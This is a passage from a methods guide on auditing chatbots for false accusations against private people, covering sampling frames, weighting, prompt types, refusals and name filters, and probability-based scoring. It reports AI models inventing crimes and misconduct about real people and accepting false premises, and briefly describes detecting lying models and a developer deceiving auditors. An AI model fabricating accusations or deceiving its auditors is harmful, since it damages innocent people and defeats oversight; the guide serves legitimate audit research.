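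Without a sampling frame, meaning a defined list to draw names from, even a careful test can't show how often a model fails. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a manual check for defamation of private people in five languages. The testers asked for information about private people and also tried to get the models to accept a made-up lawsuit as real. The models mostly refused to write about the people and, except in Serbian, almost always rejected the lawsuit. But the results varied a great deal from name to name, and the report doesn't say how many names the testers used or how they chose them, so readers can't tell how the models would have done with a different set.

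### Where to find names

| List | Who is on it | Cost | Facts available | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata and Wikipedia | People with an entry | Free, but slow to process in bulk | Many, with gaps | Towards famous people, men and white people |
| Voter file | Registered voters | Varies with local access rules | Birth date, address, sometimes gender and race | Leaves out non-citizens and people who don't register |
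| Professional register | Licence holders in one field | Often free to search | Licence details, rarely demographics | Covers licensed professions only |
| Real chatbot queries | People whom users ask about | High, because someone must work out who each name refers to | Whatever the conversation mentions | Towards the interests of that chatbot's users |
| Volunteers | People who come forward | A payment and some time for each person | Anything they agree to tell | Towards the curious and the worried |
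| Invented names | Nobody | Very low | None | Useful only as a control |

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, is the easiest place to start. It gives each person a unique number, which distinguishes people who share a name, and it stores facts as separate entries that software can read. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) spent about 130 hours processing the whole database and kept 243 kinds of fact that it records for at least 100 people each. One of them is "convicted of", which gives an auditor a starting point for checking accusations. A blank entry doesn't prove that someone has no convictions, because volunteers add only the facts they have.

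The larger problem is that people with Wikipedia entries aren't representative of the population. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) put the people in Wikipedia-based name datasets at 75% white and 80% male. In one such dataset of about 1.1 million entries, they found that 30 nationalities made up 87% of the test portion. Some entries were horses or places rather than people. An audit based on Wikipedia can give a reliable rate for people who have articles, but most residents of any country don't have one.

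Voter files come much closer to the general adult population. The Florida file that AlNuaimi and colleagues used covers 15 million people and includes each voter's self-reported gender, race and birth date. Few other lists include all three, so voter files are attractive for comparing groups. But each file covers only one place, and the race categories are often imprecise or inconsistent.

For a question about one profession, the official register is usually the best list to sample from. People need a licence to practise, so the register includes obscure members as well as prominent ones. Auditors should check what each row represents. The Hong Kong register of licensed finance professionals in the same study had 519,860 rows but only 117,232 different people, so drawing rows at random would favour people with more entries.

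Where no register exists, a networking site is a tempting substitute. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, searched LinkedIn to build a list of 939 estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. He then put 2,400 requests to four models with web search, such as asking for the best estate agent in Warsaw. The models named only 26 of the 939 people. His software identified 1,876 mentions of individuals in the answers, and 128 of them, or 6.8%, matched the list. (The 0.5% in the paper's subtitle has a larger denominator, every phrase shaped like a name.)

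The low overlap in that study shows that a LinkedIn list can be a poor guide to the people a chatbot brings up. The list could still be useful to an auditor of false accusations, who supplies the names, whereas the study let the models choose them. Some of the mismatch arose because the matching software could not recognise names that began with a letter outside the basic English alphabet. It missed one car salesperson whom the models had named in 19 answers. An auditor who searched answers for names in this way would undercount accusations against people with such names.

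Auditors can also ask about invented people, whose lives can't be the cause of an accusation. If a model accuses one of them, the cause must be the wording of the question, the associations of the name, or a real person with a similar name. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), Staufer and Morehouse recombined common first and last names from different origins into 100 invented names, and removed any that matched real people. The models' completions were generally far more consistent for 100 famous people than for the invented names.

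It is hard to be sure that a plausible invented name belongs to nobody. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of models that label texts about public figures, screened its control names against Wikidata but notes that they may still match private individuals. An audit should therefore report accusations against invented names separately from its main rate. They are still useful for comparison, because if a model accuses invented people as often as real but obscure ones, it is probably not using any information about the real people.

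### Names from real conversations

The most direct way to find out whom users ask about is to look at what they type. The best-known attempt is *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). It is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier, but its method is still useful. The researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. They took the non-toxic English messages and had one model pick out the proper nouns. A stronger model checked the selection and removed ambiguous names. The researchers then searched Google for each remaining name, saved the text of up to ten pages, and dropped any name without a usable page.

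This left 7,919 entities, including people, companies, places and software. The saved pages for 52% of them included no Wikipedia page. A list built from Wikipedia would therefore have missed about half of what these users asked about, even after the researchers had removed names with no web pages.

The researchers asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each entity. Software split the answers into single claims and compared them with the saved pages. One score was the share of claims the pages supported, excluding refusals. On a stricter score, an answer earned a point only if every claim in it was correct, and a refusal earned nothing. The researchers compared entities with and without Wikipedia pages for eight models. All eight had lower strict scores on the entities without one, including two models that could search the web. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed the largest drops.

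The strict score treats a refusal like a false statement, so part of the drop may come from models that declined to answer. This matters for an audit of accusations because a refusal contains no accusation. The more lenient score leaves refusals out, and on that score 14 of the 15 models did worse on people than on all entities together. For example, 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about people were supported, compared with 89% of its claims overall. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which also declined most often. These figures cover errors of every kind, most of them presumably harmless. In a manual check of three models, between 19% and 27% of the claims that the software marked as unsupported were not real mistakes.

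An auditor who copies this method should change the filters. Removing ambiguous names and names without web pages makes checking easier, but it excludes people with namesakes and people with almost no public profile. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which uses the web to verify the results of people-search tools, lists a similar bias towards visible professionals among its limitations. Zhao and colleagues point out that their entities reflect the interests of WildChat users, and those people may not resemble the users of another chatbot. To estimate how often the public meets false accusations, the auditor also has to record how many times users asked about each name.

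### Sorting people by visibility

If one resident in 1,000 is famous, a random sample of 1,000 residents will include one famous person on average, and often none. Auditors can avoid this by dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

Visibility is an obvious basis for strata because it affects how much information a model has about a person. When Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, the models retained more facts about those with a greater presence on the web. This finding doesn't show which people the models falsely accuse more often, but it is a good reason to measure the groups separately.

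A practical way to measure visibility is to count how often a person's name occurs in a large body of web text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested whether models knew people's birthdays, counted names in about 3.6 billion words from C4, a public collection of web pages. The researchers made four bands of 100 names each: 2,000 or more mentions, 200 to 1,999, 20 to 199, and 5 to 19. They used the same birth dates in every band so that differences between bands could not come from some dates being easier to guess. All the names came from Wikipedia biographies, so an audit of ordinary people needs at least one more band, for names with fewer than five mentions.

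However, the count covers everyone with the same name, so a plumber called Michael Jordan would land in the top band. *Embers of Autoregression* avoided this by keeping only names that led straight to one person on Wikipedia, but an auditor interested in namesake errors needs to include people like the plumber. A rough solution is to count pages that contain both the name and the person's town or employer. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how improbable each name was under a language model, which has the same weakness, since an obscure person may have a very common name.

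For the top group, a fixed rule is simpler. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examined personal data in a collection of scraped images and captions, searched for celebrities using a list called Pantheon. The list contains about 48,000 people who were alive when it was compiled and whose Wikipedia biographies exist in at least 15 languages. "Locally known" could mean people below that threshold who appear in, say, five or more articles in a regional newspaper archive. Fixing the number before collecting any answers matters more than its exact value.

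### Counting namesakes

An auditor can count a person's well-known namesakes on Wikipedia, where disambiguation pages list the articles that share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) drew 500 names at random from these pages and found that each referred to 4.6 entities on average. This count leaves out everyone without an article. For ordinary people, an auditor can count the entries in a voter file with the same first and last name, and sort people into bands such as no namesakes, one to nine, and ten or more.

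The risk of confusion with a namesake depends on who the namesakes are as well as how many there are. A single namesake was enough to put Jeffery Battle at risk, because that man had a terrorism-related conviction, even though his first name was spelt differently. It is worth searching court reports and news archives for people with the same or a similar name, then putting anyone with a notorious namesake in a separate stratum. Models can confuse namesakes even when they are given documents about them. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models sets of documents about different entities with the same name, and the models often merged the entities or didn't make clear which one they meant.

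An accusation against "John Smith" could refer to many people, so the auditor may need to add a town or an employer to the name in the question. Staufer similarly placed up to four facts before a test sentence. For example, the models received 50 Cent's citizenship, birthplace and occupation before a statement about how many children he has.

But adding a detail to the question also changes what the audit tests. An employer looking up an applicant may type only the name, and an audit that adds a detail could miss a mix-up that the employer would see. The detail can also cause new errors. ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley concerned trade secrets, a subject he writes about, so adding a person's occupation might prompt an accusation that the name alone would not. Adding the person's town is usually safer.

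An auditor can use the name alone for people whose names are unique or who are clearly the best-known person with that name, and add the town for everyone else. If the town doesn't identify the person, the auditor can add the employer. For people with namesakes, asking both with and without these details is useful, with the results reported separately. The auditor should choose a rule in advance and apply it to the whole list, because adding details only after seeing a confusing answer will change the rate.

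### Putting the groups back together

Strata let an auditor study small groups, but they distort the overall rate unless the auditor weights the results. Suppose an auditor divides a population into three groups, with the invented person rates below.

| Group | Share of population | Person rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 98% | 0.2% | 0.196% |
| Locally known people | 1.9% | 2% | 0.038% |
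| Famous people | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Whole population | 100% | | about 0.23% |

The weighted rate is the sum of the last column. Suppose the auditor sampled 1,000 people from each group and found 2, 20 and 5 cases. Pooling them without weights gives 27 cases among 3,000 people, or 0.9%, which is almost four times the weighted rate. The error comes from the pooling rather than the samples, because locally known people make up a third of the pooled sample but only 1.9% of the population.

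The weighted figures also show that ordinary people make up more than four fifths of those falsely accused, even though their rate is the lowest. In a population of one million, these rates mean false accusations against about 1,960 ordinary people, 380 locally known people and 5 famous people.

The right weights depend on what the audit is estimating. For the exposure-weighted rate, the auditor would weight each group by its share of the public's questions instead of its share of the population, and would use rates per answer instead of rates per person.

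Weighting cannot make up for a small sample, however. Nearly all of the 0.23% estimate comes from the two cases among ordinary people. If the true rate in that group is 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 13% chance of containing no cases, which would lower the weighted estimate to 0.04%. Four cases would raise it to 0.43%. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore draw most of the sample from the largest group, though comparing the groups requires a different split.

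### When the audit finds nothing

Because the rates are low, many audits will find no cases in at least one group. That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true person rate is p, the chance of finding no case among n randomly chosen people is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1%, the chance of finding no case among 300 people is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a true rate p and n people, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no case among 300 people is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and finding none among 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

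More than half the time, a sample of 300 ordinary people from the invented population above would include no one the chatbot falsely accuses, even though it falsely accuses 1,960 such people in every million. To rule out a rate of 0.2%, the auditor would need to check about 1,500 ordinary people and find none falsely accused.

The n in the formula is the number of people. Ten answers about each of 300 people don't lower the limit to 0.1%, as 3,000 people would, because repeated answers about the same person tend to be similar. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every false accusation. If the checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The rule also assumes a random sample, so it isn't reliable for a sample of volunteers.

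### Volunteers and known victims

Volunteers can say whether a claim about their own life is true, but their reasons for coming forward may be related to what the audit measures. For example, a chatbot might falsely accuse 230 of a town's 100,000 residents, a rate of 0.23%. Suppose one in 10 of the accused volunteers for an audit, because some of them have heard that something is wrong, but only one in 100 of the other residents does. The audit then has about 1,021 volunteers, 23 of them falsely accused, and reports a rate of 2.3%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

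The error can also go the other way, because people who guard their privacy may not take part, and neither may people with a real conviction whom a chatbot accuses of something worse. Recruiting through a paid survey site makes personal grievance less of a reason to take part, but it skews the sample in other ways. The 155 EU residents in Staufer and Morehouse's first survey were 66% male and 89% white. Weighting can correct for gender and race if the auditor knows the population's make-up, but it can't correct for participants' suspicions if nobody recorded them.

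Lists of known victims are worse, since a chatbot has already accused everyone on them. If an auditor adds ten such people to a random sample of 1,000 that contains two cases, and the chatbot repeats all ten accusations, the measured rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, searched incident databases, complaints from the privacy group noyb and the research literature for false output about people. They found very few documented cases, many of which had led to a complaint.

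Asking about known victims can also make a system look better than it is. After Copilot made false claims about Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, an output filter blocked the chatbot from using his name, according to Magnussen and Böhme. An auditor who then asked about him would record no accusation, however often Copilot still accused other court reporters. His case is more useful as a reason to compile a list of court reporters and ask about a random sample of them.

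## Putting the questions to the models

An auditor with a list of people still has to decide what to ask about them. "Who is Jane Doe?" and "Why was Jane Doe convicted?" can give very different rates for the same chatbot and list, and both rates can be correct because they estimate different things.

| Type of prompt | Example | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Who is Jane Doe?" | How often someone who looks up a name gets an accusation they didn't ask about |
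| Topical | "Has Jane Doe been in legal trouble?" | How often a background check turns up a false record |
| Leading | "Why was Jane Doe convicted?" | How often the chatbot confirms a false belief the user already holds |
| Malicious | "Write a news report on Jane Doe's arrest for fraud." | How often the chatbot helps someone spread a lie |
| Request for names | "Which professors have faced harassment claims?" | What share of the people on the chatbot's list have faced no such claim |

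Neutral questions most resemble the case of Ashley MacIsaac, whose false record appeared above the results of an ordinary search. They will probably produce few accusations, so they need the largest samples. Topical questions suit an audit of what employers and landlords see, and they allow the model to answer "no". A leading question is harder to answer correctly because the model has to contradict the user. The answer counts as a false harmful claim only if the model accepts the premise, for example by giving the date of the supposed conviction or the sentence imposed.

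### Asking for names: the Turley case

The false accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley came from a request for examples. In 2023 Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. According to Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023), he added: "Please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles". One of the examples was Turley, and ChatGPT cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist. Turley had never taught at Georgetown, where the answer placed him, or taken students on a trip like the one it described. According to The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct*, ChatGPT also appears to have invented accusations against two other law professors in the same answer, so at least three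 of the five examples were probably false.

Above the Law objected that Volokh's questions all seemed designed to make the model invent something. This is partly fair, because Volokh asked for five cases with quotations, and a model that has only two real cases can meet that request only by making up the rest. An auditor can measure this effect by sending the same request with and without the number. But a student writing an essay might also ask for five examples, and Volokh's prompt didn't mention Turley, so it can't have steered the model towards him in particular.

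Such lists are unstable across repeated requests. The College Fix sent the same question and again got five accusations with newspaper sources. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem* (2023), a philosopher reports that a colleague asked a similar question and got different names, none belonging to anyone who had publicly faced such an accusation. Requests for more examples produced more invented ones. Several of the people named had published on sexual ethics, which suggests that the model was linking people to misconduct because they study it.

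An auditor can't use requests like Volokh's to estimate a person rate, because the model chooses the people. An auditor who doesn't see Turley's name in an answer learns little about what the model would generate if someone asked about him. Requests for names are more useful at the start of an audit, to find groups that may be at risk, such as scholars of sexual ethics. The auditor can then draw a random sample from such a group and ask about each person by name.

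### Leading and malicious questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims circulating in the news. It writes innocent prompts, leading prompts, and "malign actor" prompts that imitate someone who wants to spread the claim. Its August 2025 audit covered ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. On average, they repeated the false claim 35% of the time (NewsGuard, 2025).

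That figure combines the three types of prompt, so it depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of answers to innocent prompts, 30% of answers to leading ones and 65% of answers to malicious ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would report 35%. If 90% of the public's questions were innocent, 8% leading and 2% malicious, the public would get the false claim in about 13% of answers. (All these percentages except NewsGuard's 35% are invented.) An audit of accusations should therefore report the rate for each type separately.

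Companies sometimes dismiss all results from unusual prompts. After the political commentator Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements about him, Google spokesman José Castañeda replied that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", Deccan Herald reported. Such prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are still worth testing because, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains, some users want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and others want material for propaganda. Asking a leading question also doesn't take creativity, and someone who has heard a rumour about a neighbour is likely to ask one.

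Castañeda's reply also doesn't cover errors that appear without any prompting. Deccan Herald reports that customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, cancelled contracts after reading claims in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. When the company's executives checked, they found the false statements in AI-written text at the top of the results.

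Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, measured how much a misleading question changes a model's answers. They used films because the facts are easier to check than a stranger's past. For each of 1,000 highly rated films, they first made sure that the model knew the film and asked the model for its favourite character and scene. They then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", and followed up by insisting that they meant an explicit reference. They estimate that only 11.6% of the films contain one. Across 12 model versions, the models confirmed such a scene for an average of 40.9% of the films after the Hitler question and 53.3% after the follow-up.

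By the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash had confirmed a reference in 78.6% of the films, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 7.1%. Claude's figure is lower than the true share, so it must have failed to confirm some real references. Similarly, a model that denied everything could do well in an audit of accusations. Including a few people with well-documented convictions as a control would reveal this.

In a second experiment, five models each wrote two true and two false statements about every film. The researchers then asked each model to judge all the statements, and each got between 90% and 95% right, excluding cases where it said it didn't know. Next, the researchers presented each model with its own false statements as a user's favourite scenes. DeepSeek's model went along with them 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok 4 and very few cases for Claude Opus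 4. Grok and Gemini had been about equally accurate at judging the statements, so a model's answer to "Is this true?" doesn't reliably predict how it handles a question that assumes a falsehood. Results for 1,000 novels were similar.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model may be more careful about crimes than about film scenes, so the percentages don't carry over to current chatbots or to accusations. The design still applies, so an auditor should ask the neutral, topical and leading questions in separate conversations. But to study persistence, the auditor can write a fixed series of follow-up questions in advance and report the rate after each one.

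Each type of question also needs several wordings, preferably ones that real users would choose. For an audit of background checks, the auditor could collect examples from people who screen tenants or job applicants, much as Lurie and Mulligan did with searches for members of Congress. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) show how to expand a small set of examples in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. They gave a language model a structured description of how social workers use chatbots, together with examples the social workers had written, and the model generated more prompts. They compared the new prompts with the originals in content and style. The social workers found the new prompts more realistic than those from a simpler method, which gave the model only a two-sentence summary and some examples.

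### Programming interface or consumer product

To turn a model into a chatbot product, the company adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places before the user's message, and often filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. The API makes it practical for an auditor to send thousands of questions under known settings, but it leaves out most of these additions, so the answers may differ from what the public sees.

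*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* notes that API versions have fewer safety filters than the browser versions, so API results may be an upper bound. That is plausible for fabrications, but less so for namesake errors, which web search can introduce. A practical compromise is to collect most answers through the API and repeat a random sample of the questions in the consumer product. If the two rates differ, the product's rate describes the public's experience.

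The additions can also have large effects of their own. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built TRACE, an open test system that lets a researcher change one component at a time. He used it to ask six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a simulated search tool always returned the same ten articles, including one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. One such article falsely attributed views about the 11 September attacks to Abdul El-Sayed, a real Senate candidate.

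Hagar varied only what the system remembered about the user, over 3,000 runs. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election raised the share of answers citing the dubious article by 6.3 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 5.5 the share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited these articles. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and TRACE doesn't reproduce any commercial product. Still, an audit that uses only accounts with no memories could miss errors that distrustful users would see.

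The simulated search tool is also useful for auditing accusations. If it returns a fixed set of pages, such as one about an innocent man and one about a convicted namesake, the auditor can measure how often the model merges the two men. Live search shows what users get, but the auditor can't easily tell whether an error came from the search or from the model's summary. A third run with search turned off shows what the model produces from training alone.

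According to NewsGuard, two users may also get different answers because of their language, location or subscription tier. The Apertus models rejected a made-up lawsuit less reliably in Serbian than in the other four languages, so an auditor should ask about Polish estate agents in Polish, and have a native speaker check that "in legal trouble" doesn't become "guilty" in translation. If an auditor using the API adds a system prompt telling the model to say when it is unsure, the model may decline to answer more often than the public product does. The auditor should publish any such prompt word for word.

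### Refusals and blocked names

In late 2024, users discovered that some names made ChatGPT stop with an error message. Techdirt's *The Curious Case of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. Reddit users came up with conspiracy theories about Mayer's name, but 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported the same errors for Turley and Zittrain, both well-known law professors. A report in the AI Incident Database traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. At least two of the names belonged to people ChatGPT had falsely accused. According to TechSpot, Hood had threatened to sue, and OpenAI eventually added the filter on his name. TechSpot also reported that Mayer's name had started working again.

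Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the consumer apps, not the API. Like Copilot's filter on Martin Bernklau's name, the filter would have hidden any accusations against Turley from an audit of the apps, but an audit through the API might still have found some. The filter also blocked harmless answers about anyone else with one of these names.

An answer can lack an accusation because the model declined, the model had no information about the person, a filter blocked the name, or the connection failed. The auditor should repeat the question after a failed connection and leave the failure out of the results. The other three outcomes count in the denominator of the answer rate, but the auditor should record each in its own column. To identify a name filter, the auditor can ask for a harmless sentence containing the name and see whether that fails too. The auditor should also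 check refusals for implied accusations. For example, "I can't discuss Jane Doe's criminal record" implies that she has one.

NewsGuard's figures show how much refusals can change the interpretation of the results. In 2024 the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of cases, and either repeated them or refused to answer in 49%. A year later they answered every prompt and repeated false claims in 35% of cases. The other rows below follow from these figures.

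| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Correctly rejected the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

As a share of all prompts, false claims almost doubled, as NewsGuard emphasised, and correct responses rose as well. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. The first row of the table matters most to someone worried about false accusations, because a refusal does much less damage than an invented conviction. The full table is needed to see that the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

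### Scoring claims instead of reading answers

Reading free text takes a lot of work, and a rare accusation may not appear in any of the answers collected. An alternative is to choose the claim in advance and measure how probable the model makes it. Staufer's WikiMem does this with the 243 kinds of fact he drew from Wikidata, which include "convicted of". It fills test sentences with a name and a possible value, as in "Jane Doe was convicted of fraud". It then calculates the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the sentence:

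NLL(h, v) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here h is the person, v is the value, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token wₜ given the tokens before it. A lower NLL means the sentence is more probable under the model.

The NLL alone is misleading, because a model may find "murder" a likely ending for such a sentence whoever the person is. WikiMem corrects for this with the score

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

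The first bracket, the subject calibration, measures how much Jane Doe's name raises the probability of the sentence compared with a generic subject h₀, "this person". The second part, the similar-name adjustment, makes the same comparison for scrambled versions of her name, h̃, such as "Enaj Doe", and averages the results. Subtracting this average removes the effect of how the name looks or sounds. The weight α controls the size of the adjustment.

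Staufer sets α to 1, which simplifies the formula. NLL(h₀, v) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, leaving

s(h, v) = average of NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

With this setting, the score compares Jane Doe only with similar names, so the generic subject has no effect on it. The invented numbers below show how the score works.

| Value | NLL, "this person" | NLL, Jane Doe | Average NLL, similar names | Subject calibration | Similar-name adjustment | Score |
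|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 25 | 20 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Murder | 22 | 19 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Perjury | 28 | 26 | 26 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sentence about murder has the lowest NLL for Jane Doe, so it is the most probable of the three. But the fraud sentence gets the highest score, because her name raises its likelihood the most.

In the last step, WikiMem ranks the true value against 100 counterfactual values taken from Wikidata entries about other people. It counts the fact as memorised if the true value ranks first. It also measures how far a first-ranked true value leads the best counterfactual, compared with the usual gap between values.

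The wording also affects these results. For well-known people, Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true value first in 38.8% of the tests on average. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any of its 11 wordings succeeded, the rate rose above 80%. Adding other facts about the person to the sentence lowered the rate in every model he tested.

Although WikiMem includes "convicted of", Staufer's reported results cover only occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship. The method is difficult to apply to false accusations because most people have no true value for "convicted of". Every test sentence assumes a conviction, so the ranking compares crimes with each other, not guilt with innocence. Some crime will rank first even for someone the model has no information about. An auditor would at least need to check whether the top-ranked crime leads by a wider margin for the real person than for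 invented people.

### LMP2: a version for closed models

WikiMem needs the model's probabilities for sentences that the auditor chooses. Companies' chat APIs generally don't provide these, and at most give probabilities for text the model generates. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse therefore adapted the method into a tool called LMP2. It gives the model a sentence that breaks off two characters into the last word, such as "Jane Doe's eye colour is bl", and tells it to output only the corrected ending. The tool uses up to five wordings for each fact, and ends them with the first two characters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of characters. It calculates an association strength for each completion, based on how often it appears and how probable it is, and a confidence score based on how much the completions agree.

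The researchers measured the gap between famous and invented people, described earlier, on eight models. The gap suggests that the confidence score detects information about individuals. But high confidence didn't mean an answer was correct. For example, many models confidently completed "handedness" with "ambidextrous".

The researchers then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names, with each participant choosing three of 50 features. The model's top answer was right 45% of the time overall and at least 60% of the time for 11 features, with gender the highest at 94%. Another of the 11 was the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight who chose it. The right answer was presumably zero, and models often default to zero for a similar question about killers' victims. Only three participants tested "convictions", and the top answer was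 right for one of them, so the study provides almost no evidence of how often GPT-4o would invent a conviction.

The two-character hint may also make the model look better informed than it is. Few eye colours begin with "bl", and many random pairs of letters don't begin any. The correction for a generic person should remove some of this advantage. The problem is more serious for accusations, because a prompt such as "Jane Doe was convicted of fr" asserts a conviction and supplies the first letters of the crime.

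*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a follow-up paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), points out that a correct answer could come from a memorised record, an inference from the name or a guess based on what is common, and that an auditor can't tell which from the output alone. It recommends that an audit specify what it counts as an association, what evidence it requires, what the output can't establish, and what the evidence is for, such as a user's own understanding or a legal complaint.

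Association scores also don't show how often users will read a false claim. A model may strongly associate someone with fraud yet decline every question about that person's past, or a filter may block the answer. Conversely, if a model spreads its probability evenly over fifty crimes, no single crime stands out in the ranking, but an answer may still contain one of them. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* acknowledges that its method can't predict how likely its results are to surface in everyday use. Scores are better suited to screening a long list of people to decide which ones to ask the model more free-text questions about. The auditor should also ask the model about a random sample of the low scorers, to find out what the screening misses.

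### What more access buys

| Access | What it adds for an audit of accusations |
|---|---|
| Consumer product | The text users see, including the effects of filters and search |
| API, text only | Many more answers, with known settings |
| API with token probabilities | LMP2-style scores based on probabilities as well as counts |
| The model itself | WikiMem's full scores, a copy that never changes, and internal signals |
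| The company's records | The questions users ask, and how often they ask about each person |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. In one experiment, small neural networks acted as auditors and estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With the larger networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An answer rate is also an average over outputs, so asking more questions should generally help an auditor more than access to the model's internals.

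Access mattered more for detecting lies by language models. The researchers scored their detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector without access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples, while one with access to a single layer scored 0.92 after 100. The detectors with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but fell to 0.67 on new types. These methods may not help much with fabricated accusations. In the training examples, the models gave wrong answers to questions that they otherwise answered correctly, but a model that invents a conviction for an obscure person may have no correct answer to give.

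In a third experiment, the researchers simulated a developer who deceived the auditor by sometimes reporting a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A detector given only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had, but access to the internal layers improved it. An auditor of chatbots faces a similar risk if the company can recognise the audit's account and give it more cautious answers. The auditor can partly protect against this, without any special access, by repeating some of the questions from ordinary user accounts.

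## Repeated answers, changing models and reproducibility

An auditor who asks a chatbot "Who is Jane Doe?" twice may find a fraud conviction in only one answer. The chatbot may have sampled different tokens by chance, the web search may have found a different page, or the company may have replaced the model between the two questions. Chance differences average out over many answers, but a new model can change the rate the auditor is trying to estimate, so the auditor needs a way to tell these causes apart.

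### Why the same question gets different answers

The most familiar cause of varying answers is that the software draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines reports giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

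The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. After the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

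Temperature zero is a poor choice for an audit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the result. Suppose that, in answer to a yes-or-no question, a model falsely accuses Ann 5% of the time and Bob 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it never accuses Ann and always accuses Bob, so the average rate of false accusations rises from 32.5% to 50%, although the model is the same. The audit should use the temperature that the public gets, or the API's default if the company doesn't publish that temperature.

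To measure one source of variation, the auditor holds the others as steady as possible.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random draw of tokens | Repeat the exact question within a short period, with search off |
| Computation | Do the same at temperature zero |
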